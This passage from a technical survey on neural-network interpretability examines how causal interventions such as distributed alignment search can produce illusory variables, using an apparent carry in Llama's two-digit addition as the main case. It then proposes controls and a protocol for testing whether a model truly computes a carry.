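| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
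| All 3,072 numbers in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the hidden state, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that contribute most to choosing the name. Removing the ignored part changes the effect little in the hidden state but removes most of it in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect one in almost every MLP that lies between two parts of a model that pass information to each other, and they think it very unlikely that all these MLPs take part in the task.

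In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the inventors of DAS reject the label "illusion" and call the evidence for it weak. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they argue that a swap that changes 4.2% of its answers has found nothing. The measure of preference can also mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

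In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of each direction. Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts and had to work only on that pair. An "algorithm" that returns the source's answer would pass such a test in any model.

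Wu and colleagues mainly object that the test for illusions also rejects directions that nobody doubts. In the copying network, the third unit carries the number from input to output. But part of the h₃ direction also has no effect on the output, because lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues remove that part of h₃, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and repeat the swap from 5 into 1. The output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is only a fifth of the original effect.

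That figure depends on whether the remaining part, which is shorter than 1, is rescaled to length 1 before the swap. Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. They say that doing so would increase the loss, but direct calculation gives an output of 5, with no loss. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps two fifths of its effect, more than h₃ does. So neither version of the test singles out the illusory direction in this network, and the objection holds even though the example is not quite right.

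Wu and colleagues explain that such cases are common because a network's hidden states vary with its inputs, and there is no reason for the next step to use all of that variation. In the hand-built addition network, x + y − z varies from input to input although the output does not depend on it, and copying the unit for x + y also copies some of this variation. They regard this as a fact about the geometry of hidden states. They also point out that, if different axes are chosen, the copying network computes q − q + q, so it can be described as copying its input in two ways.

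Makelov and colleagues accept that their small example looks different in other axes. They argue that in a real model the new axes would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of other components, and that there is good evidence these components do different jobs. The two sides later came closer together. Geiger, an author of the reply to Makelov and colleagues, is also an author of Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). In its conference abstract, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to such swaps.

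Makelov and colleagues recommended running DAS on the hidden states between layers, because later layers receive information about a token position only through them. Their results support this advice. But an apparent carry has turned up in these same hidden states in Llama.

### Reading from one direction and writing to another

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem that can arise even when the network ignores nothing. They begin with a thought experiment about grammar. A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Suppose we add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and affects nothing else. A swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb could make the model continue "The woman next to the counter" with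 "are". The swap would make it look as if the model had a variable through which gender determines number.

The definition uses two directions, for a feature that an input either has or lacks:

- A discriminative direction u separates the inputs. The hidden state's component along u is above some threshold δ_disc for every input with the feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it.
- A steering direction v controls the output. Pushing the component along v above a threshold δ_steer produces one kind of output, and pushing it below −δ_steer produces the other.

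An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it joins a discriminative direction, u, to a steering direction, v, that is causally independent of u in the network. The network may still use u for something else, as a real model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and v may be active in normal runs. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case of parasite features.

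More general linear maps make this easier because they can read from one direction and write to another. Let Φ be the matrix of an invertible linear map. If we swap only the first of the new coordinates, the hidden state becomes

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w

where r is the first row of Φ and w is the first column of its inverse. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The swap measures the difference between source and base along r, then moves the base's hidden state by that amount along w. In a rotation r and w are identical, which gives the formula for DAS with one direction. In other linear maps the only requirement is ⟨r, w⟩ = 1, so r and w can be almost at right angles, and w can be long enough to turn a small difference into a large change.

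A made-up addition network shows how this can produce a carry. Its hidden state has three numbers:

- k, which is 1 if the ones column has a carry and −1 if it doesn't
- a, the complete answer, which the network has looked up in a table
- t, which is 0 in every normal run

The output is a + t, and the network never uses k. On 27 + 64 the hidden state is (1, 91, 0), and on 18 + 11 it is (−1, 29, 0).

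Now let r = (1, 0, 0) and w = (1, 0, 5). With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, the difference along r is −2. The new hidden state is (1, 91, 0) − 2 · (1, 0, 5) = (−1, 91, −10), and the output is 81, as if we had removed the carry in column addition. If we swap the base and source, the output for 18 + 11 rises from 29 to 39, which is also correct. If both sums have the same carry, nothing changes. The IIA for the carry is therefore 100%, even though the network looks up its answers.

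The map does this by holding t − 5k fixed instead of t, so t changes whenever k does. A different w would give a different variable. With w = (1, 0, 3.5), the same "carry" adds 7, and the answer to 27 + 64 becomes 84.

A rotation can't do this here. Reading and writing along (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between k and t, changes the answer by only 1, and no other direction in the plane of k and t changes it by more. But if the network recorded the carry as 10 and −10, the same rotation would change the answer by 10 and pass every test.

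### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists under three assumptions. The first two are that a steering direction and a discriminative direction exist. The third concerns three distances:

- ε_gap, the smallest distance along v between any normal hidden state and the nearer steering threshold
- ε_max, the largest component along v in any normal hidden state, ignoring its sign
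- ε_spread, the largest difference along u between two inputs of the same class

The two directions must not lie on the same line, and the distances must satisfy

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

The inequality comes from two conditions on the map. Let m be the distance that a swap moves the hidden state along v for each unit of difference along u. If base and source belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2δ_disc along u, and the swap must move the hidden state past the threshold from wherever it starts, so m · 2δ_disc must be at least ε_max + δ_steer. If they belong to the same class, the swap must not move the hidden state across a threshold, so m · ε_spread must be less than ε_gap. A suitable m exists if the inequality holds.

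For example, suppose normal hidden states stay within 1 unit of the middle along v, and the thresholds are at 4 and −4. Along u, one class lies between 1.5 and 2.5 and the other between −2.5 and −1.5. Then m = 2 works. A swap between classes moves the state at least 6 units along v, so even a state that moves up from −1 reaches at least 5, which is past the threshold. A swap within a class moves it at most 2 units, so even a state that moves up from 1 reaches no more than 3.

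The proof builds the map by setting r = u and

w = (1 − λρ)u + λv

where ρ = ⟨u, v⟩ measures the overlap between the two directions and λ sets the amplification. This gives m = λ(1 − ρ²) + ρ, so λ can produce any m that the example needs, even if u and v are at right angles. Nothing in the construction asks whether the network connects them.

For pairs in the same class, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the output unchanged. This agrees with the algorithm only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer, which a model trained on English would not do for "The woman next to the counter". This limitation matters less for the carry, because the algorithm also predicts the true sum when the swap leaves the carry unchanged.

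For rotations there is a similar theorem with stricter conditions. Since r and w have to be the same, the swap uses the direction halfway between u and v. (The published proof uses u − v, which amounts to reversing the steering direction.) The component along v after the swap is then half the difference between source and base along u, plus the average of their components along v. A rotation can't amplify a small difference, so the theorem requires

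δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer

A further condition is that, for hidden states of the same class, the spread along u plus the spread along v must be less than 2ε_gap. In the example, the spreads add up to 1 + 4, far above the limit of 1.5, so the theorem guarantees a linear map but not a rotation. Rotations are therefore safer, as long as the model doesn't record the feature much more strongly than necessary.

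### Variables that the model has no reason to contain

Sutter and colleagues expect real models to meet these conditions for many pairs of directions, but they test this by training maps rather than by measuring the distances. Their maps are only slightly more flexible than rotations. The researchers rotate the whole hidden state, apply an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swap the first of those two coordinates.

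In practice, the linear step only stretches or shrinks the plane along two perpendicular axes, so an angle and two scaling factors describe it. This is enough to make the direction we read, r, differ from the direction we write, w. If we stretch the plane by a factor of 4 along one diagonal and shrink it to a quarter along the other, r and w are 83 degrees apart. With a rotation, the angle between them is always zero.

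The first experiment turned the thought experiment about grammar into a task for Pythia-1B. All the subjects were singular, but the map had to make feminine subjects produce plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues trained it on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others. The map gave considerable control over the verb, while rotations did so less consistently.

They repeated the experiment on two other models. The table shows the factor by which the swap increased the likelihood of the intended verb form relative to the other form, in each model's best layer.

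| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8 | 17 |

These figures are converted from the logarithms in the paper. The result for rotations is more worrying, because in GPT-2 medium they controlled the verb as well as the more flexible maps did, even though no rule of English connects a subject's gender with the number of its verb. Sutter and colleagues mention that rotations may be finding parasite features in this model, but leave the question open. For comparison, a map trained on the real rule, that a verb agrees with its subject in number, made the intended form about 74 times more likely in Pythia-1B.

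In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The adjectives should determine the answer, but the map was trained on 600 pairs to use the noun instead, with entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. Afterwards, a swap from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert could push the model towards "negative" even though both sentences expressed praise. At layer 22, swaps between the two topics made the intended word 37 times more likely relative to the other word.

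All the nouns and adjectives in the 400 test pairs were new, so the map hadn't memorised particular words. It had learned a general connection between topic and sentiment that there was no reason to expect the model to use. In the control, swaps between two sentences on the same topic should have left the answer unchanged, but they also pushed the model towards the word assigned to that topic.

### The apparent carry in Llama

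Finding a gender variable that appears to control a model's choice of verbs is unlikely to mislead a researcher, because nobody expects a model to choose verbs that way. Finding a carry could mislead more easily, because a carry belongs to a familiar algorithm. Trying a slightly more general map was also a natural next step after a search using rotations had failed to find the carry in the benchmark.

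Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts of the form "The sum of 27 and 64 is". They used only sums that the model got right and made the swaps at the last token. At each layer they made 20 training passes over 34,400 pairs, which took 95 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested the result on 1,000 pairs.

Rotations with a single direction again failed to align reliably with the carry. Maps with a linear step succeeded at many layers, and best at layer 20. From IIA alone, one would conclude that Llama has a carry and that rotations were too rigid to isolate it, so Sutter and colleagues checked this by examining the plane the map had learned.

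They moved the hidden states of randomly chosen test prompts to points across this plane and recorded how each answer changed. The normal hidden states formed two separate clusters along one diagonal, one for sums with a carry and one for sums without. Both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay along the other diagonal, away from both clusters.

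Moving a hidden state from one cluster to the other should therefore not change the answer, even though this move removes a carry. The swap changes the answer only because it replaces one slanted coordinate and keeps the other, which produces a hidden state that normal sums don't produce. The same is true of the made-up network, where normal states have k = 1 or k = −1 with t = 0, and copying both k and t never changes the answer.

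The same kind of map gave a very different result for the real rule about singular and plural verbs. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. The direction that separated the two groups also changed the output. This contrast with the carry is the most direct evidence that the map created the carry found in Llama.

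### Deleting the plane and changing the size of the carry

If the model needs a carry that lies in the learned plane, removing the plane should cause errors in its sums. Sutter and colleagues set the hidden state's component in the plane to zero at layer 20 and then ran the later layers.

| What they removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane with the apparent carry | 98.8% |
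| A random plane, average of 10 trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The loss is tiny. A model that relied on this plane to detect a carry would have to guess without it, and a wrong guess makes the answer wrong by 10. Since a little under half of all sums have a carry in the ones column, the model would get roughly half of all sums wrong. The observed loss is still about two and a half times the margin given for random planes, so the plane may play a small role.

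However, a small loss of accuracy after deleting part of a language model doesn't fully establish that the model wasn't using that part. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts can compensate for the missing one. Llama might also keep copies of the carry in other directions. Deleting one of two copies could leave the accuracy unchanged, just as swapping one of two averaged units moves the output only part of the way.

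In the other test, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps at layer 20 in which the carry variable had to add or subtract n instead of 10, for each n from 1 to 9. With n = 7, removing the carry from 27 + 64 must change the answer from 91 to 84, a result no sensible method of addition would produce. Each map succeeded on at least 96.6% of the swaps.

The method finds a variable worth 7 as readily as one worth 10, so it would probably have found the one worth 10 whether or not the model uses a carry. The original result is therefore very little evidence about how the model adds. But the test doesn't show that the model lacks a carry. A model with a genuine carry might also allow a flexible map to build variables worth 3 or 7, and the genuine variable would then be hard to tell apart from them.

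The mechanism behind these shifts is also unclear. Since the two clusters are compact, the swap moves every hidden state by roughly the same amount in the same direction. If numbers lay only on circles, this could not add 7 to all of them, because adding 7 would mean rotating each circle, which moves opposite points in opposite directions. The map may be using another part of the representation, such as the straight part of the number helix, or later layers may respond to the change by adjusting the answer. Either explanation would fit a steering direction unrelated to carrying.

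### Whether the two directions are really independent

The term "parasite feature" applies only if the two directions are causally independent, which Sutter and colleagues say is hard to define for a neural network. They use the term informally and think either of two conditions should generally be sufficient. The first is that the directions concern unrelated things, like gender and number. The second is that they don't interact in the computation, so that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary set by the steering direction.

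The first condition resolves the grammar example but not the carry, because whether the ones column has a carry is closely related to the tens digit of the answer. The carry therefore depends on the second condition, to which the objection from Wu and colleagues still applies. In the hand-built network that stores x + y, the direction for x + y is a mixture of x + y + z, which the output uses, and x + y − z, which it ignores. These two don't interact either, but x + y is clearly a genuine variable.

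The behaviour of normal hidden states distinguishes the two cases better than independence does. In the hand-built network, when x + y is larger and z is the same, the hidden state has a larger component along the direction that controls the output, so the difference reaches the output without a swap. In Llama's plane, sums with and without a carry have about the same component along the steering direction, so a researcher can see, without a general definition of independence, that this connection is missing.

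Sutter and colleagues also point out that any pair of directions that meets their theorem's conditions will pass the test, and they consider such indiscriminate acceptance typical of unfaithful explanations. This is a good reason to distrust the test, but it isn't evidence against any particular variable that passes. As they acknowledge, Llama could still have a carry in a non-linear form even if the one found in a plane is false.

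The experiments are convincing about this plane at layer 20, but not about earlier steps. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama combines the numbers in the MLP of layer 18, and the answer appears in the hidden state soon afterwards. The model has probably finished the addition by layer 20, so a carry found there could be left over from an earlier step. Deleting it would then do no harm, even if the model had needed it two layers before.

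## Controls that separate a real algorithm from an apparent one

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can't check a search for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B against the right answer, because nobody knows how the model adds. They can do so with a network whose algorithm they know, and one way to get such a network is to train the algorithm into it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which does this. IIT chooses in advance where the network will store a variable and changes the network's weights until swaps there have the effect that the algorithm predicts, whereas DAS freezes the network and searches for the place that stores the variable.

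For (x + y) + z, we could reserve a group of eight units, L, for s = x + y. We copy these units from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3, and adjust the weights if the network outputs anything other than 12. Over many pairs, training reduces

Σ loss( A[s ← b′](b), N[L ← b′](b) )

along with the ordinary error on sums without a swap. If the swap loss reaches zero, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, at least for the inputs that the loss covers.

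*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that IIT never swaps the parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, so those parts can still contribute to the computation. In its example, a network with three nodes should compute 3x + 2, and the algorithm assigns a variable to only one node. That node can pass every swap test even though the other two also affect the output. For instance, it might compute 3x while a later node adds the 2.

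The same thing could happen in a network that adds three digits. Suppose two spare units both hold x + y, and the output layer adds one and subtracts the other. Their contributions cancel in every ordinary run and in every swap of L, so IIT has nothing to correct. But if we copy only the first spare unit's value from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3, the output rises from 6 to 12.

Strict IIT, the version that Gupta and colleagues propose, adds a second loss. It swaps an unassigned part u and penalises the network if the answer is no longer the correct one for the base, y:

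Σ loss( y, N[u ← b′](b) )

This would correct the two spare units. Unassigned parts can still add a constant to the output. The formula also swaps only one part at a time, so it could miss two parts that can each compensate for the other.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way. For 85 of them, the algorithm comes from Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into a transformer's weights. Tracr's own networks have a known algorithm too, but most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. The last transformer performs the task of naming the right person. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap succeeded every time on validation data. When they trained the same networks with IIT alone, some parts outside the intended algorithm still had large effects on the answer.

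They used the models to compare methods for finding circuits, not to test DAS, but we could use similar networks to resolve two doubts about the carry. We could train one network to use a carry and give DAS the same 1,024 training pairs that Dalton used on Olmo. If DAS missed the carry there, its failure to find one in Olmo would be very weak evidence that Olmo doesn't use one. We could train another network to add without a carry, and if a flexible map found one anyway, the map must have created it.

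These checks catch faults in the search, but they don't show that an ordinary language model stores a carry in a form the search can find. The variables in InterpBench occupy whole attention heads or MLPs, and each network performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues note that such networks have too few features to show superposition, where a model packs many features into the same few dimensions. Finding a carry in Llama could be much harder.

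### Interventions chosen to split the candidates

If the algorithm is unknown, the next best option is to choose interventions on which the candidate algorithms disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* automates this choice. Its main experiment again uses three MNIST digits per image and shows the observer only images where colour matches size, but the ink now ranges from green to red. The first digit is a pointer. A value below 5 selects the left digit, and any other value selects the right one. The network has to decide whether the selected digit is at least 5.

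The networks have one internal unit for each digit, which may respond to the digit's shape, its colour or a mixture of the two. Every network that fits the candidate descriptions scored at least 98.6% on new images where colour matched size, and those whose units respond to colour scored 100%. But a description based on shape made wrong predictions about these colour-based networks for 32% of the interventions that changed a digit's colour or replaced the digit.

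Ordinary image classifiers failed in the same way. After training on 60,000 images, they made no errors on new ones, but they contradicted the shape rule 26% of the time when the experimenters edited a single digit. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error rate fell to 3% as the training set grew.

The method, interventional separation selection (ISS), works as follows:

1. Keep every candidate description that agrees with the network's answers so far.
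2. Find the cheapest intervention on which two of these candidates differ by more than 0.05 in the probability they predict. Changing a digit's colour costs as much as the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replacing a small digit with a large one, or the reverse, costs 1.
3. Carry out the intervention on the network and discard the candidates that its answer contradicts.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

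ISS then certifies that, if the true description of the network was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate predicts the network's answer to within 0.05 on every permitted intervention up to the cost limit. Several candidates may remain and describe different mechanisms, as long as the differences don't affect the answer on interventions within that limit.

With a limit of 0.5, ISS needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. Choosing interventions at random with the same stopping rule had a total cost of 33.9. The experimenters checked each certificate against every permitted intervention. All 1,728 runs in which the true description was among the candidates ended with a correct certificate.

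In the three-digit task, a single well-chosen swap, such as from 5, 1, 9 into 1, 2, 3, can distinguish the proposed algorithm from most of the competing explanations.

The certificate can be false if the candidate set lacks the right description. One test used three networks built with a separate route for the pointer. Every candidate treated one unit as the pointer's value, but in these networks that unit had no effect on the answer. Setting the unit by hand would have exposed the mistake, but ISS rarely did so because every candidate predicted the same result. With a cost limit of 1 and such internal interventions allowed, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate and no warning.

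Random interventions provide a partial remedy, because their choice doesn't depend on where the candidates disagree. Twenty of them, carried out after the certificate, exposed 69% of the false ones. In general, to catch a set of candidates that is wrong on a share ρ of interventions, with a probability of 1 − β, we need about

ln(1/β) / ρ

random interventions. For candidates that are wrong 5% of the time, a 95% chance of catching the error requires about 60.

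A search for the carry could fail in the same way. Suppose one candidate has only the carry at a certain location, another has the whole ones sum there, and in both, the later layers use the stored value. ISS would try swaps that distinguish the carry from the ones sum, but it might never test whether the location matters. The candidates should therefore include one in which the location has no effect.

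ISS also requires the location of each variable. In these networks each digit had its own unit, but in a language model DAS would first have to find the locations. If it found the wrong directions, the true description would again be missing from the candidate set.

### Comparing swapped states with natural ones

Even a well-chosen swap may produce a hidden state that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swaps of single coordinates always avoid this only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. The hand-built network that stores x + y in one unit and z in another meets this condition. If the second unit stored x instead, copying a sum of 3 into a state where x is 9 would give a combination that no three digits produce.

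The paper compares natural and swapped states using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three intervention methods it examined, including Boundless DAS on the price task, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states.

An unnatural state doesn't make a result wrong. If the later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it, the answer is the same as it would have been for a natural state. The danger is that the swap activates a part of the network that natural inputs never activate, and this part then produces the expected answer. The paper illustrates this with a small classifier whose hidden state has four numbers:

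| Class | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The next layer has three units, and the classifier answers A if any of them is active. The third unit becomes active only if the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which doesn't happen in any of the four natural states.

To turn B into A, we can add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the classifier outputs A, but only because of the third unit. The second B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and activates the first unit, which natural A states also activate. Both interventions succeed, and we can't tell from the outputs alone that one of them depends on a pathway that is never active in normal operation.

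Such a state can also cause errors later. In an extended version with a third answer, C, the first altered state makes the classifier answer C when another part of the network supplies a signal of 0.9, whereas a natural state would not. The paper therefore recommends testing swaps in several contexts and reporting how far they move the hidden state. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, follows this advice. Its interventions moved hidden states by 6 to 13% of the natural spread between prompts in an early layer, and by up to 60% in a late one.

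Researchers can also train DAS to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural states that already have the desired values, then add a penalty for the distance between the swapped state and this average. On the price task, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. On artificial data, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. In further tests on artificial data, alignments with smaller distances tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on.

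Suppose we copy the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64. The tens sum is still 8 and the last digit is still 1, but the carry is now 0. The new state should resemble the state for a sum like 20 + 61, which has the same three values. If the layer also stores the ones sum, the swapped state would be unnatural even if the carry is genuine, because a ones sum of 11 always comes with a carry of 1.

This control would flag the apparent carry in Llama as suspicious, because the swap produces states that normal sums don't. It wouldn't flag the two-neuron network in which h₂ has no effect. There, the swap from 4, 5, 6 into 1, 2, 3 gives (8.49, 4.24), exactly the natural state for 4, 5, 3, even though part of the change came from the ignored neuron. A small distance therefore doesn't rule out an unused route. The paper says that reducing the distance only lowers the risk, and it offers no general way to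 tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Random networks and meaningless targets

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study of 2009. The researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks: run the entire analysis on systems that can't contain the proposed mechanism, and see how often they score as well. With B such controls, the p-value is

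p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If we run DAS on 20 networks with random weights and none reaches the trained network's IIA, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of them reach it, p is 3/21, or 0.14.

Comparing a trained network with copies that have random weights can change a conclusion. The paper trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's hidden states. The probes did clearly better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

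The paper also objects that researchers usually report IIA as a single number without an uncertainty estimate. On 400 pairs, an IIA of 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way from sampling alone, and repeating the search from other random starts may change the result further.

Different controls rule out different explanations. A control with random weights tests whether a map can produce the right answers without a trained network, as the powerful maps did on the names task. It would be a poor test of the apparent carry in Llama, because a trained model can separate sums with and without a carry along one direction and control the tens digit along another. A random network is unlikely to do both, so even a false carry should score higher in the trained model. A meaningless target in the same trained network, such as the "carry" worth 7, is a better control here.

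A random control can also correct a calculated baseline, such as the 50.5% for the carry. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) tested random subspaces on the arithmetic task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The random subspaces scored only 26% in both Llama and Gemma, presumably because the benchmark's pairs have the same carry less often than random pairs do.

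With a baseline of 26%, the corrected DAS score in Llama rises from 7% to 38% on average, and from 29% to 53% at the best layer. Gemma's average of 31% is now slightly above the baseline instead of far below it. These scores make the case for a carry in Llama stronger than the first calculation suggested, but they don't rule out a false carry.

Muratore and Mathis also trained an edit that writes a chosen carry value into Gemma without using a source input. It produced the requested answer 64% of the time, while swapping in values from real sums did so 51% of the time, and chance was 50%. The edit has some control over the answer, but if values taken from real sums don't have the same effect, this control is poor evidence that Gemma itself uses a carry there.

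### A protocol for "this model computes a carry"

There is no established standard for combining these controls. The sequence below combines the methods described so far and applies them to a language model that adds two-digit numbers. The hypothesis is that some location stores the carry from the ones column, and that later layers use it to raise the tens digit by 1.

We first need to list the rival accounts of what the location holds. The table shows the answer each one predicts after a swap into 27 + 64.

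| What the location holds | Source 18 + 11 | Source 28 + 17 |
|---|---|---|
| the carry | 81 | 91 |
| the ones sum | 89 | 95 |
| the tens digit of the answer | 21 | 41 |
| the whole answer | 29 | 45 |
| nothing the model uses | 91 | 91 |

The first source separates all five accounts. The second has the same carry as the base, so it tests whether the swap changes anything it shouldn't. A model that looks up its answers in a table or adds on circles doesn't need its own row, because its hidden states would still have to hold one of these things. The exception is a false carry that the alignment map creates, which would match the first row. The later steps are mainly for detecting it.

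1. **Calibrate the search.** Train two small networks with strict IIT, one that uses a carry and one that doesn't, and run the planned search on both. If it misses the carry in the first, a later failure can't count against the hypothesis. If it finds a carry in the second, a later success can't count for it.

2. **Fix the places to search.** Choose the layers, token positions and type of map before looking at the results. The layers should include some before the answer appears, which in Llama means before the MLP of layer 18. It counts against the hypothesis if the carry turns up only after the answer is available, since it may then be left over from an earlier step or have nothing to do with the addition. A carry that exists only inside one MLP would give the same result, so this evidence is fairly weak.

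3. **Swap informative pairs.** Report IIA separately for pairs with different carries and pairs with the same carry, and add at least 60 random pairs that played no part in choosing between the accounts. The hypothesis is in trouble if the answers match another row of the table, or if pairs with different carries do no better than a random subspace of the same size.

4. **Test a held-out range of numbers.** Fit the directions on numbers from 10 to 59, then test them on numbers from 60 to 99. Because the same last digits occur in both ranges, also leave every number that ends in 7 out of the training pairs. If the model still adds the new numbers correctly but the swaps fail, the directions don't represent a general carry.

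The new sums should serve as sources and as bases in separate tests. Muratore and Mathis ran a similar pair of tests on multiple-choice questions, using directions that represent the position of the right option. When they copied the value from a question with digits as labels into one with the original labels, the swap worked at least 92% of the time. When they copied it from a question with the original labels into one with digits, the swap worked less than half the time, although the model answered 95% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. The directions represented the right option's position for both kinds of question, but the model's answers didn't depend on them alone when the labels were digits. If new sums work as sources but not as bases, the model may also have a second way to add them.

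5. **Compare the swapped states with natural ones.** After the carry from 18 + 11 replaces the one in 27 + 64, measure the distance to natural states for sums like 20 + 61. Also check whether natural sums with and without a carry differ along the direction that changes the answer. If they don't, as in the plane that Sutter and colleagues examined in Llama, the swap is supplying a connection that the model lacks. This would be the best evidence against that particular carry. A large distance by itself is much weaker evidence, because the layer may store the ones sum as well.

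6. **Search for a control target.** Define a variable p that is 1 if the first number ends in 5 or more, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that subtracts 10p from the total and then adds it back gets every sum right, but no sensible method of addition would use it. With 27 + 64 as the base and 14 + 28 as the source, both sums have a carry, but p changes from 1 to 0. The control therefore predicts 81, while swapping a real carry leaves the answer at 91.

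One control is to train the same kind of map for another property p, such as whether the second number is even, with the same number of pairs, and score it on pairs that have the same carry but a different p. This is repeated for 20 or more such properties. If many of them score as well as the carry, the carry's high IIA is very little evidence of how the model adds.

7. **Delete the carry.** In every sum, overwrite the proposed carry with its average value from sums that have none. If the model relies on it, the sums with a carry should come out exactly 10 too low, and the others should stay right. With random last digits, 45% of the answers should change. Errors of other sizes would suggest that the deletion has damaged something else.

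If the answers don't change, the model may have a second copy of the carry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two nodes each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Deleting one node never changes the output, but setting it to 1 when the input is 0 does. A swap can therefore reveal an effect that deletion misses. The final test is to overwrite the carry at once in every location where a swap or a probe has found it. If the model still adds correctly, it doesn't need any of those copies.
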